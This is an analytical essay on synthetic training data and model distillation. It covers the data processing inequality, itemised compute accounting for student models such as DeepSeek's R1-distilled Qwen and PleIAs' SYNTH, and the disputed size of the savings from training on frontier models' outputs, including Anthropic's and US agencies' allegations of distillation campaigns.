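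Leaks can't explain the results of the experiments with invented people, whose biographies and questions don't exist anywhere else. They are also unlikely to explain EntiGraph's results. Without access to the texts, GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the student it had helped to train, so it can't simply have passed on memorised answers. Leaks remain a possible explanation for the results from large synthetic collections until somebody searches those collections for reworded test questions as well as exact copies.

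Third, the gains may be real but limited to the skills that benchmarks measure. In a forum discussion called *Phi-4*, one commenter argued that a developer can greatly improve a model on tasks with checkable answers without making it more capable in general. Another expected phi-4 to be brittle outside the areas it had imitated. This commenter saw the team's removal of test questions as only slight evidence against this, and wanted results from broader tests such as the software benchmark SWE-bench.

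Kimi K2, whose training included rewritten pages and a large synthetic set of tool-use demonstrations, later scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. This makes it hard to argue that models trained partly on synthetic data are good only at exams. The score doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed, since nobody trained the same model without it. There is better evidence that the gains are uneven. For example, phi-4 is strong at mathematics but poor at recalling obscure facts.

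### Can processing data create information?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out any benefit from synthetic data. Let X be whatever the student should learn about, D the original data and Z the trained student. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the student reveals about X. If the student learns about X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Rewriting D before training can't raise this limit, because the rewrites depend only on D and on choices unrelated to X.

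*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result in statistics, that a synthetic sample never carries more Fisher information than the sample used to generate it. Fisher information measures how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 artificial patients from data on 100 real ones. A standard formula would then give a margin of error one-tenth as large as for the original data, but the researcher would know nothing more about real patients.

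The inequality is correct, but it often describes a different situation from the one developers are in. A teacher has usually trained on far more text than its student, and it can pass on some of what it learned. A reliable check adds information too. Li and colleagues write S for any such outside signal, and the limit becomes

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the last term is what the signal reveals about X beyond the original data. If a model trains only on its own unfiltered output, that term is zero. Its information about X can then stay the same or fall from one round to the next, as it does in model collapse.

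Model-written text can also help a student when nothing new enters from outside, because mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to use the information. The number 8,633 already determines its factors, 89 and 97, so a text that states them adds nothing for a learner with unlimited compute, but it helps one that lacks the compute to search for them. Real students have limited compute, and a teacher can do some of the work for them and write down the result.

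Finzi and colleagues make this precise using pseudorandom generators, which are programs that expand a short random seed into a much longer sequence. By the usual measures, the sequence holds essentially no more information than the seed. But they prove that it holds far more for any learner with realistic limits on compute, because such a learner can't distinguish it from true randomness. The extra information in this proof is useless noise, but the experiment with rule 54 shows that a simple computation can also produce structure worth learning. AlphaZero, a larger example, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and ended with megabytes of learned parameters and superhuman play.

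Finzi and colleagues also use the theory to recommend making synthetic data with transformations that are hard to reverse, since an easily reversed one adds little that a learner couldn't have worked out for itself. A worked solution to a difficult problem would then be more useful training data than a rephrased paragraph, which loosely fits the slow gains from paraphrases in the EntiGraph experiment.

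Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract from data, but not whether that structure is useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues showed in experiments with cellular automata and chess that computation can add learnable structure, but those experiments don't show how much of the gain from rewritten web pages comes from this added structure. If this account is right, a student trained on a teacher's text needs less compute partly because the teacher has already done some of the computation.

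## Adding up the compute behind a student model

A student model's apparent compute savings depend on how much of its teacher's compute is counted. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with a student that DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B's base model on text from R1. The paper estimates 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the student and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B, over 2,000 times as much. It reports that the student does better on the AIME mathematics competition (86% against 76%) and about as well on GPQA's science questions.

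### The lines of the account

| Line | FLOP | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6*NDP* | *N*: student's active parameters; *D*: tokens kept as training data; *P*: passes over them |
| Generating the data | 2*TD*/*a* | *T*: teacher's active parameters; *a*: share of generated tokens that the developer keeps |
| Grading the data with a model | 2*GD*/*a* | *G*: grader's active parameters |
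| Training the student's base model | *B* | |
| Training the teacher | *wM* | *M*: compute used to train the teacher; *w*: share charged to this student, from 0 to 1 |

The total is

*C* = 6*NDP* + 2*TD*/*a* + 2*GD*/*a* + *B* + *wM*.

The first three terms sum to the marginal compute, and all five sum to the cumulative compute. Whoever does the count chooses *w*, so a cumulative figure means little unless its source states the rule for setting *w*.

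If several students train on the same data, the compute for generation and grading can be split equally among them. If the teacher reads a long passage before it writes, each token it reads also takes about 2*T* FLOP. Checks by an ordinary program, such as comparing a final answer with a key, add almost no compute.

Generation takes more compute than training the student when 2*TD*/*a* > 6*NDP*, which simplifies to *T* > 3*aPN*. With one pass and no discarded text, *a* and *P* are both 1, which gives the earlier threshold of three times the student's active parameters. With three passes, the threshold rises to nine times. If the developer also discards two-thirds of the outputs, it falls back to three times.

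### Recomputing the 2,000-fold saving

Wani and colleagues count only the compute used to generate the data and train the student. They assume a teacher with 685 billion parameters, 800,000 examples of 750 tokens each, and one training pass. Generating the 600 million tokens then takes 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so *T* should be 37 billion, which makes the compute for generation 18.5 times smaller. The paper is inconsistent about which parameters it counts. Its figure for training DeepSeek-V3, 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fits that model's active parameters, but its figure for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses all 235 billion parameters. Using only the 22 billion active parameters would give 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

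The token count is too low by a factor of about seven. The dataset in *DeepSeek-R1* has 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained its students on it for two or three passes. With 4.3 billion tokens and three passes, generation takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training takes 6.2 × 10²⁰. The sum, 9.4 × 10²⁰, is close to the published figure, but only because the errors nearly cancel. Generation is now about a third of the total instead of 97%.

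This still leaves out the discarded answers. DeepSeek did not publish the share of answers it kept, but it reported that creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours on H800 chips, which match the H100 in peak speed for this arithmetic. That is eight times the 622 H100-hours that Wani and colleagues estimate for generation and training together. If the chips ran at 5–20% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, 5,000 hours comes to between 9 × 10²⁰ and 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 to 11 times what the kept tokens alone would take. The difference would cover the rejected answers and the calls to DeepSeek-V3, which judged some of the answers. The table uses 2 × 10²¹ FLOP as a middle figure for creating the data.

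| What the count includes | Student's compute (FLOP) | Compared with 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wani and colleagues' estimate | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 2,000 times less |
| The same, with 37 billion active parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 24,000 times less |
| And 4.3 billion tokens | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 3,300 times less |
| And three training passes | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,800 times less |
| And rejected answers and judging | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 660 times less |
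| And the student's base model | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About equal |
| And the whole of the teacher's training | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times more |

The corrections to the marginal compute matter little compared with the last two rows. They are also uncertain, because DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples for its first six students. The Qwen3-8B student came later, and its dataset may have been a different size.

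The saving disappears once the base model's compute is counted. The figure for Qwen3-8B is the compute for pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens, or 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²). DeepSeek's student starts from the base model that this pretraining produced. The original comparison therefore counts only the last stage of training for the student and only pretraining for Qwen3-8B, although both models depend on the same pretraining.

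Comparing the last stages with each other would be fairer. Alibaba has not published all the compute it used to turn the base model into the finished Qwen3-8B, but it reported 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation for one of its small Qwen3 students. If the chips were similar to H100s and ran at 20% of peak speed, that is about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek's marginal compute. On this evidence, DeepSeek's method took no less compute than Alibaba's, let alone 2,000 times less.

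Wani and colleagues' figure for ordinary fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. They estimate that three passes over 10 billion tokens of specialised text take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, again excluding the compute used to train the base model. That is less than twice their figure for distillation, which here is also fine-tuning, but on text that a teacher model wrote.

The last row of the table adds Epoch AI's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training R1. An estimate from DeepSeek's GPU-hours is slightly lower, around 3.6 × 10²⁴, and Wani and colleagues list 5.2 × 10²⁴. With any of these figures, the student has more compute behind it than Qwen3-8B's pretraining took. But Qwen3-8B also had a teacher, since Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones. If the teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, adding its pretraining brings Qwen3-8B's total to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The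 totals for the student and Qwen3-8B are then roughly equal, given how uncertain the teachers' figures are.

### Dividing a teacher's cost among its uses

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward one student can seem unfair, because DeepSeek built R1 as a product and would have trained it anyway. It also causes double counting. If the totals for seven students each include the same teacher's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding them together counts that training run seven times, as 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

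The alternative is to divide the compute. In the table below, seven is the number of models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its original dataset, including its own base model. The ten trillion tokens in the last row are an invented figure for all the text the teacher ever generates, for both students and customers.

| Rule for the teacher's training | Teacher's compute charged to the student | Student's total with its base model |
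|---|---|---|
| Charge all of it | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Divide equally among seven students | 5.7 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Divide by tokens written, out of ten trillion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Splitting the teacher's compute by tokens is probably closest to how a company would recover a model's cost through its prices. But the shares are never final, because each new student or customer lowers everyone else's. They also don't measure how much compute someone without a teacher would need, since even the first student requires a whole teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for logit distillation, training a teacher for a single student wastes compute, a result that depends on counting all of the teacher's compute.

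The compute used to produce the data is easier to divide. Wani and colleagues note that an organisation can reuse a teacher's output for several students. If seven students share the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used for generation and judging in the example, the marginal compute for each falls from 2.6 × 10²¹ to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that a developer count everything it used to produce the final system, including any teacher it trained or paid for, but leave out free and openly available resources that already existed. They argue that records of how people made open models and datasets are often inconsistent, and that anyone can start from these resources without effort. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a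 company could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of its count.

Under this rule, DeepSeek would not count the compute behind Alibaba's open base model, but it would still have to count the R1 teacher it had just trained, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A university that downloaded R1 and made an identical student would count only about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less. The rule reasonably measures what each developer contributed, but it would give very different numbers for two models with the same abilities.

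A developer who buys text from a closed model usually doesn't know how large that model is. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. Alpaca's developers, for example, paid OpenAI less than $500 for their 52,000 examples. At $2 an hour, $500 rents an H100 for 250 hours, enough for about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 10% of peak speed. If OpenAI charged at least what it cost to generate the text, generating it took at most roughly that much compute. The price doesn't show how much compute went into training the teacher.

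### SYNTH's published account

Few developers publish enough to fill in these lines, but PleIAs did for SYNTH. *It's All Training* reports 16,044 hours on H100 chips for the whole project, including development. Generation took 10,804 of these hours and training took 4,936. Fine-tuning, evaluation and searching for related passages took the remaining 300 or so.

Producing the final corpus took 6,145 hours. PleIAs trained four models on it, and the table compares their training hours with that figure. The hours for the largest model are an estimate based on its size, its number of training tokens and the speed at which its chips ran.

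| Model | Training tokens | GPU-hours of training | Corpus production as a multiple of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 176 | 35 |
| 321 million parameters | 199 billion | 864 | 7 |
| 594 million parameters | 158 billion | 843 | 7 |
| 13 billion parameters, 1 billion active | 50 billion | About 500 | 12 |

Producing the corpus took more than twice as long as training all four models. The formula predicts this, because the main generators have 12 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the 594-million-parameter student. Even with the student's two passes over the data, generation takes more compute than training once the teacher is more than six times as large as the student.

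The corpus and the four models account for about 8,500 hours. The other 7,500 hours, nearly half the project, must have gone into development, such as trial versions of the pipeline and models that PleIAs used only for testing. Only someone who already had the finished recipe could skip most of this work.

PleIAs did not record how fast its chips ran during every job, so it assumes 20% of peak speed, which gives 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the final corpus. The 2*TD* rule gives only 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for a 12-billion-parameter model generating 80 billion tokens. Processing the teacher's input could explain much of the gap, because the model that generates answers takes in two passages along with each question. The chips may also have run at closer to 10% of peak speed.

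The GPU-hours leave out the 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro that produced training examples for the models that write questions and answers. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, but the omission is probably small. Even a model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the 133 million tokens in these examples, or 3% of the estimate for the corpus.

The teachers' own training is a far larger omission. PleIAs points out that producing the final corpus took 1/164 of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, but the generators are about that size and also took compute to train. For arithmetic problems PleIAs used Qwen3-8B, whose pretraining alone took about 390 times as much compute as producing the corpus. The main generators came from Google's Gemma 3, and Google also had to train Gemini.

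PleIAs divides the hours spent producing the corpus equally among its four models, which adds 1,536 hours to each. With a hundred models, the share would be 61 hours. PleIAs has an incentive to release the data, since every outside model trained on it makes the corpus appear to have taken less compute per model. Equal division can give odd results, however, as with the 56-million-parameter model, whose 1,536-hour share is nearly nine times what its own training took.

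### Chains of teachers

Students trained on SYNTH also depend on the models that taught their teachers. Gemini wrote examples for the Gemma models that wrote the corpus, and Google had already used another teacher model to pretrain Gemma 3. A full count of the compute behind the students has to include these earlier teachers.

How much compute the earlier links add depends on their size. If each teacher in a chain took a quarter as much compute to train as the model it taught, all the teachers together would add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or one third, of the last model's compute, and a count that stopped after one or two links would miss little. SYNTH's chain instead goes from very large models to very small ones, so most of the compute is at the start, where nobody outside Google can measure it.

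The links can also form a loop. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base and used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1-Zero. R1-Zero then generated reasoning examples, and DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model, rewrote them in a more readable style. DeepSeek started training R1 by training V3-Base on the rewritten examples. But DeepSeek-V3 had learned to reason from an earlier model in the R1 series.

Adding the published totals for V3 and R1 would count the pretraining of V3-Base twice. Listing every training run that contributed to the student and counting each run once avoids this. The list also shows how much compute each run used. DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 beyond V3-Base. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of them, although it directly contributed a few thousand examples to R1's training.

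Some teachers' outputs get into the training data by accident. For example, the web pages that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base included answers from OpenAI models. Nobody knows how much of this text there was. If it made up 1% of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, it would be 148 billion tokens, 34 times as many as in the dataset that DeepSeek generated for R1's students.

This text added nothing to DeepSeek's marginal compute, because other people had generated it and posted it for their own reasons. A strict cumulative count would include the compute behind the OpenAI models that wrote it. But that would add the compute of the same few teachers to nearly every model pretrained on recent web pages, so the count would no longer help to tell those models apart. Leaving accidental text out is more practical, though it means that "trained from scratch" no longer implies "trained without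 a teacher". Some of the improvement in base models since 2022 may come from such text, and the usual compute counts would not show it.

### DeepSeek-V3's $6 million

The best-known budget in this debate comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and all later training took 5,000. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

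The number is plausible for what it covers. Pretraining a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing this in 2.664 million chip-hours would require the chips to run at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the top of Epoch AI's usual range. That speed is realistic because DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

Casper and colleagues use the budget as an example of what they call the distillation loophole. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-series model, but the $6 million doesn't include the cost of training that teacher model. They argue that such narrow accounting can hide large costs.

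DeepSeek's later figures suggest that the omission was small in this case. The 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 would cost $294,000 at the same price, about 5% of V3's budget. This may overstate the missing amount, because V3's teacher was an earlier model than the finished R1. Most of R1's compute was the pretraining of V3-Base, which the $5.576 million already includes. The omission would be much larger for a developer who trained on the outputs of another company's model, because the developer's budget would include none of that model's pretraining.

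The excluded experiments probably matter more. According to Epoch AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If DeepSeek is similar, its total for V3 would be more than twice the quoted amount, not counting salaries and other costs. DeepSeek says it ran preparatory experiments for R1 with a smaller model on A100 chips, but its table of R1's training costs lists only H800 hours.

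The budget is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of running V3's training once, with the method already worked out, but not of what DeepSeek paid to develop V3. The 5,000 hours of later training, worth $10,000, cover only the stage in which V3 learned from R1's reasoning, after DeepSeek had already paid for the base model and the teacher.

### Matching the count to the question

A developer deciding whether to make one more student needs to know the marginal compute. In the running example, this is about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁰ if the data already exists. Wani and colleagues' estimate for the student is a marginal figure of this kind. Whether that compute is worth using also depends on how much the student will write. An 8-billion-parameter student uses 5.8 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token than R1. If its answers are good enough and no longer than R1's, it saves as much compute as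 its marginal compute after about 45 billion tokens. Saving enough to cover the base model's pretraining as well would take about 30 trillion tokens.

Reproducing the student from nothing requires training both the base model and the teacher, about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any experiments needed to find a method that works. The teacher's compute counts in full because someone starting from nothing has no other users to share it with. The amount of experimentation is hard to predict. Epoch AI notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute, which suggests that knowing a method works reduces the experimentation needed. The total describes the route that Alibaba and DeepSeek took and is not a minimum, since another developer might reach the same ability without pretraining two separate base models.

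Compute counts don't include human work, so human-written web pages add zero FLOP, while the same number of tokens generated by a model increases the total. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer can lower a project's compute by paying people to write the data, or lower its cost by having a model write it. Two models trained on similar data can therefore have very different compute totals.

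Forecasting what a given amount of compute can achieve is harder, and marginal compute is particularly misleading for it. Wani and colleagues plot test scores against training compute and conclude that students follow a new and far more efficient curve. Their 8-billion-parameter student scores 86% on AIME and is plotted at 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That compute alone would pretrain a model of the same size on only 18 billion tokens, about two per parameter, and such a model would be unlikely to solve competition problems. The student's score depends on 36 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining that the plot leaves out.

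A forecaster who wants to know when an ability will first appear should look mainly at the compute available for training teachers and for the experiments behind them. Once the ability exists, marginal compute is useful for estimating how soon others can copy it, if they can get a good base model and the teacher's text. The two forecasts can differ greatly. In the example, R1 took about 1,500 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek then needed to turn an existing base model into a student.

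Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to produce an auditable, itemised report that gives the calculation for each activity and the reason for each estimate or exclusion. Regulators could then choose the total that suits their question. For a student model, the report would need to list the base model, the data and the teacher separately and name each model involved, so that a regulator adding up several reports can avoid counting the same training run twice.

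## How much compute developers save by training on frontier models

Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. A company with a tenth of the compute can't train such a model from scratch, but it can train on text generated by another company's frontier model. People who have studied this disagree widely about how much of the gap it closes.

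### Epoch AI's estimate

If both companies can make the same saving, the gap between them stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore looked for methods that help the poorer company more. It doubts that inventing better algorithms does this, because testing them takes a lot of compute and both companies can copy each other's ideas. Training on a rival's outputs is more promising, since only the company that is behind has a stronger model to learn from.

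The first evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's text. They needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models when judged by their scores on GPQA's science questions, and orders of magnitude less when judged by the MATH competition problems. Epoch AI distrusts both figures because they differ so much. DeepSeek trained the models only on R1's text, not on its full probabilities as Epoch AI describes, which makes the example more relevant to outsiders.

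Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means roughly a sixth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the saving from teacher models' text, because other parts of the training method had also improved. Olmo 3 scored about ten points below Qwen3 32B on GPQA, so the comparison also depends on the benchmark.

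Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This is the weakest of the three examples, because OpenAI can train its small models on the output probabilities of its own larger models, which competitors can't see, and because voters can miss gaps in knowledge, as they did with the early copies of ChatGPT.

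Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a developer training on a frontier model's outputs can get close to that model's broad abilities with several times less compute, and can save much more if it wants only a narrow skill. A fivefold saving would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to a twofold one. Epoch AI doubts that the saving is as large as tenfold, because small models trained this way lose abilities, may do well mainly on the benchmarks they were tuned for, and still need their own reinforcement learning. The leading developer also keeps improving its models during the months a new training run takes.

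Developers will find it hard to cut their total compute several-fold by using a teacher model's text only for fine-tuning. Suppose a base model takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and another 2 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune to a given level of ability. If the teacher's text reduces fine-tuning to 5 × 10²² FLOP, that stage takes a quarter of the compute it did before, but the total falls by only about 5%. To save much more, the developer has to use the teacher's text to reduce the size of the base model, the length of pretraining or the number of experiments.

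DeepSeek-R1 seems to be a case of a follower overcoming a tenfold gap in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, took 4 × 10²⁵. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on another model's outputs, because DeepSeek also had its own engineering advances and knew from o1's release that reasoning models worked.

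### The case that the saving is shrinking

In August 2026 the analyst Ben Thompson wrote that developers were now distilling during reinforcement learning and that this was making distillation more important. Lambert disagreed in *How distillation is used today*. During reinforcement learning, an outside model can do little more than grade the student's own attempts. Lambert argued that model graders are too unreliable to give a big improvement and that Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is too expensive to use as a grader. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

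Lambert had written in his newsletter, Interconnects, in February that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another company's model can't generate them. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, a teacher model can supply a smaller share of the total. The strongest teachers are also hard to use, as the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams found.

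Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people had oversold the effect of training on other models' outputs. Reinforcement learning needs a few successful attempts to reinforce, and a teacher model's text conveniently provides them. Without a teacher, a developer could use repeated rejection sampling on its own model, though this takes more compute. Even with a teacher's answers, the developer still has the harder work of building varied tasks and graders that a model can't fool.

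Millidge's main evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without a teacher model's reasoning traces. Microsoft has since tried to train a recent model the same way. Millidge doubts that the company removed every reasoning trace from the training text, because the internet is now full of them. The same doubt applies to R1-Zero, because its pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

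This is good evidence that a well-funded developer could manage without a frontier teacher. It is weaker evidence for Millidge's further claim that the real leaps in ability come from reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 already had most of its mathematical ability after imitation, and Qwen2.5-32B did far better after imitating R1 than after being trained directly with reinforcement learning. How much each method contributes probably depends on the skill and on the size of the student model.

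Kevin Xu visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026 and concluded in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026) that those who train on American models mainly lack data. American companies buy worked solutions from human experts through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Xu reports that China has no comparable industry but expects one to appear if developers need it, in which case losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. If Xu is right, much of the saving is in wages, which a FLOP count leaves out.

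Xu also thought that independent companies such as DeepSeek needed this text much more than developers inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi, both large technology companies, are evidence against this claim if they are correct.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic makes the opposite case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which says that the rapid progress of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It published more counts of exchanges (requests to Claude and their replies) in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

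| Company named by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
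| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, though they cover different periods. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That count overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added.

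Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own systems. The names in the first column are allegations. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the attributions because the company hasn't released the underlying records. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the teacher model and supports limits on chip exports to China.

The number of exchanges doesn't directly measure how much training data a developer obtained. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, and Moonshot used Claude's replies to answer its own customers and saved at least some of those replies.

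Interconnects estimated in February that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. At the same length, 190 million exchanges would contain 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens, hundreds of times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. The amount of distinct text could be much smaller, because long coding sessions tend to resend the same material with each request.

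Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, perhaps the work of a small team. That is plausible for a model of DeepSeek's size, but the number of exchanges isn't enough to establish it, because the s1 project got a large improvement in mathematics from a thousand well-chosen examples. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, DeepSeek was generating more than 150,000 exchanges every five hours by July.

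Anthropic has published almost nothing about the effect on the student models, which is the evidence that would matter most. The company says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in reasoning, coding and using software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says students can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. Without knowing the students' starting models and test scores, nobody can convert these findings into a compute saving.

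### The US government's claims

Other accusers are less specific about quantities. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, doubted in April that the student models' abilities would last. He argued that companies relying on this method would struggle as detection improved.

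On September 8 the NSA, an American intelligence agency, published an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies wrote that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, a security news site. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

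Billions of tokens are enough for a substantial fine-tuning set, but they don't show that distillation is central to any developer's strategy. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no independent accounting of that cost. According to SecureWorld's summary, the advisory links the campaign to V3 and R1 but lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among DeepSeek's targets. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out months after the original V3 and R1, so they could have influenced only later versions.

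The advisory also contradicts Lambert on whether Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. It says that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train K3. The White House had already made a similar accusation in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report, published around the same time as the advisory, says that only one of its cases involved Fable, and that this was an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up.

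K3 ranked above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking is weak evidence either way, because a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass that model on tasks with checkable answers.

### Chinese documents and the replies

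Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the process.

In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training text in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents working on programming problems.

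These papers are better evidence than Anthropic's attributions that the practice exists, because the developers describe it themselves. They reveal less about how important it is, because the datasets are small and GPT-4o was far from the frontier by 2026. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to use American models.

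A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Neither side gave a measurement.

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In July, after the accusations about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on the companies' behalf. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) says the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and apply a double standard, because many American companies also train on Chinese models. The ministry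 also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying.

The American and Chinese governments both accept ordinary distillation. Kratsios has called it vital for making smaller, more efficient models, but objects to large-scale covert collection. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft.

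### An experiment that would separate the views

A direct test would train several copies of one base model on the same problems. Researchers would first train one copy on a frontier model's reasoning traces, another on traces from the best open model, and a third on its own checked solutions. They would then give all the copies the same reinforcement learning and measure how much compute each needed to reach a given score. The tests would include some written after the traces were collected, so that no copy could have trained on them.

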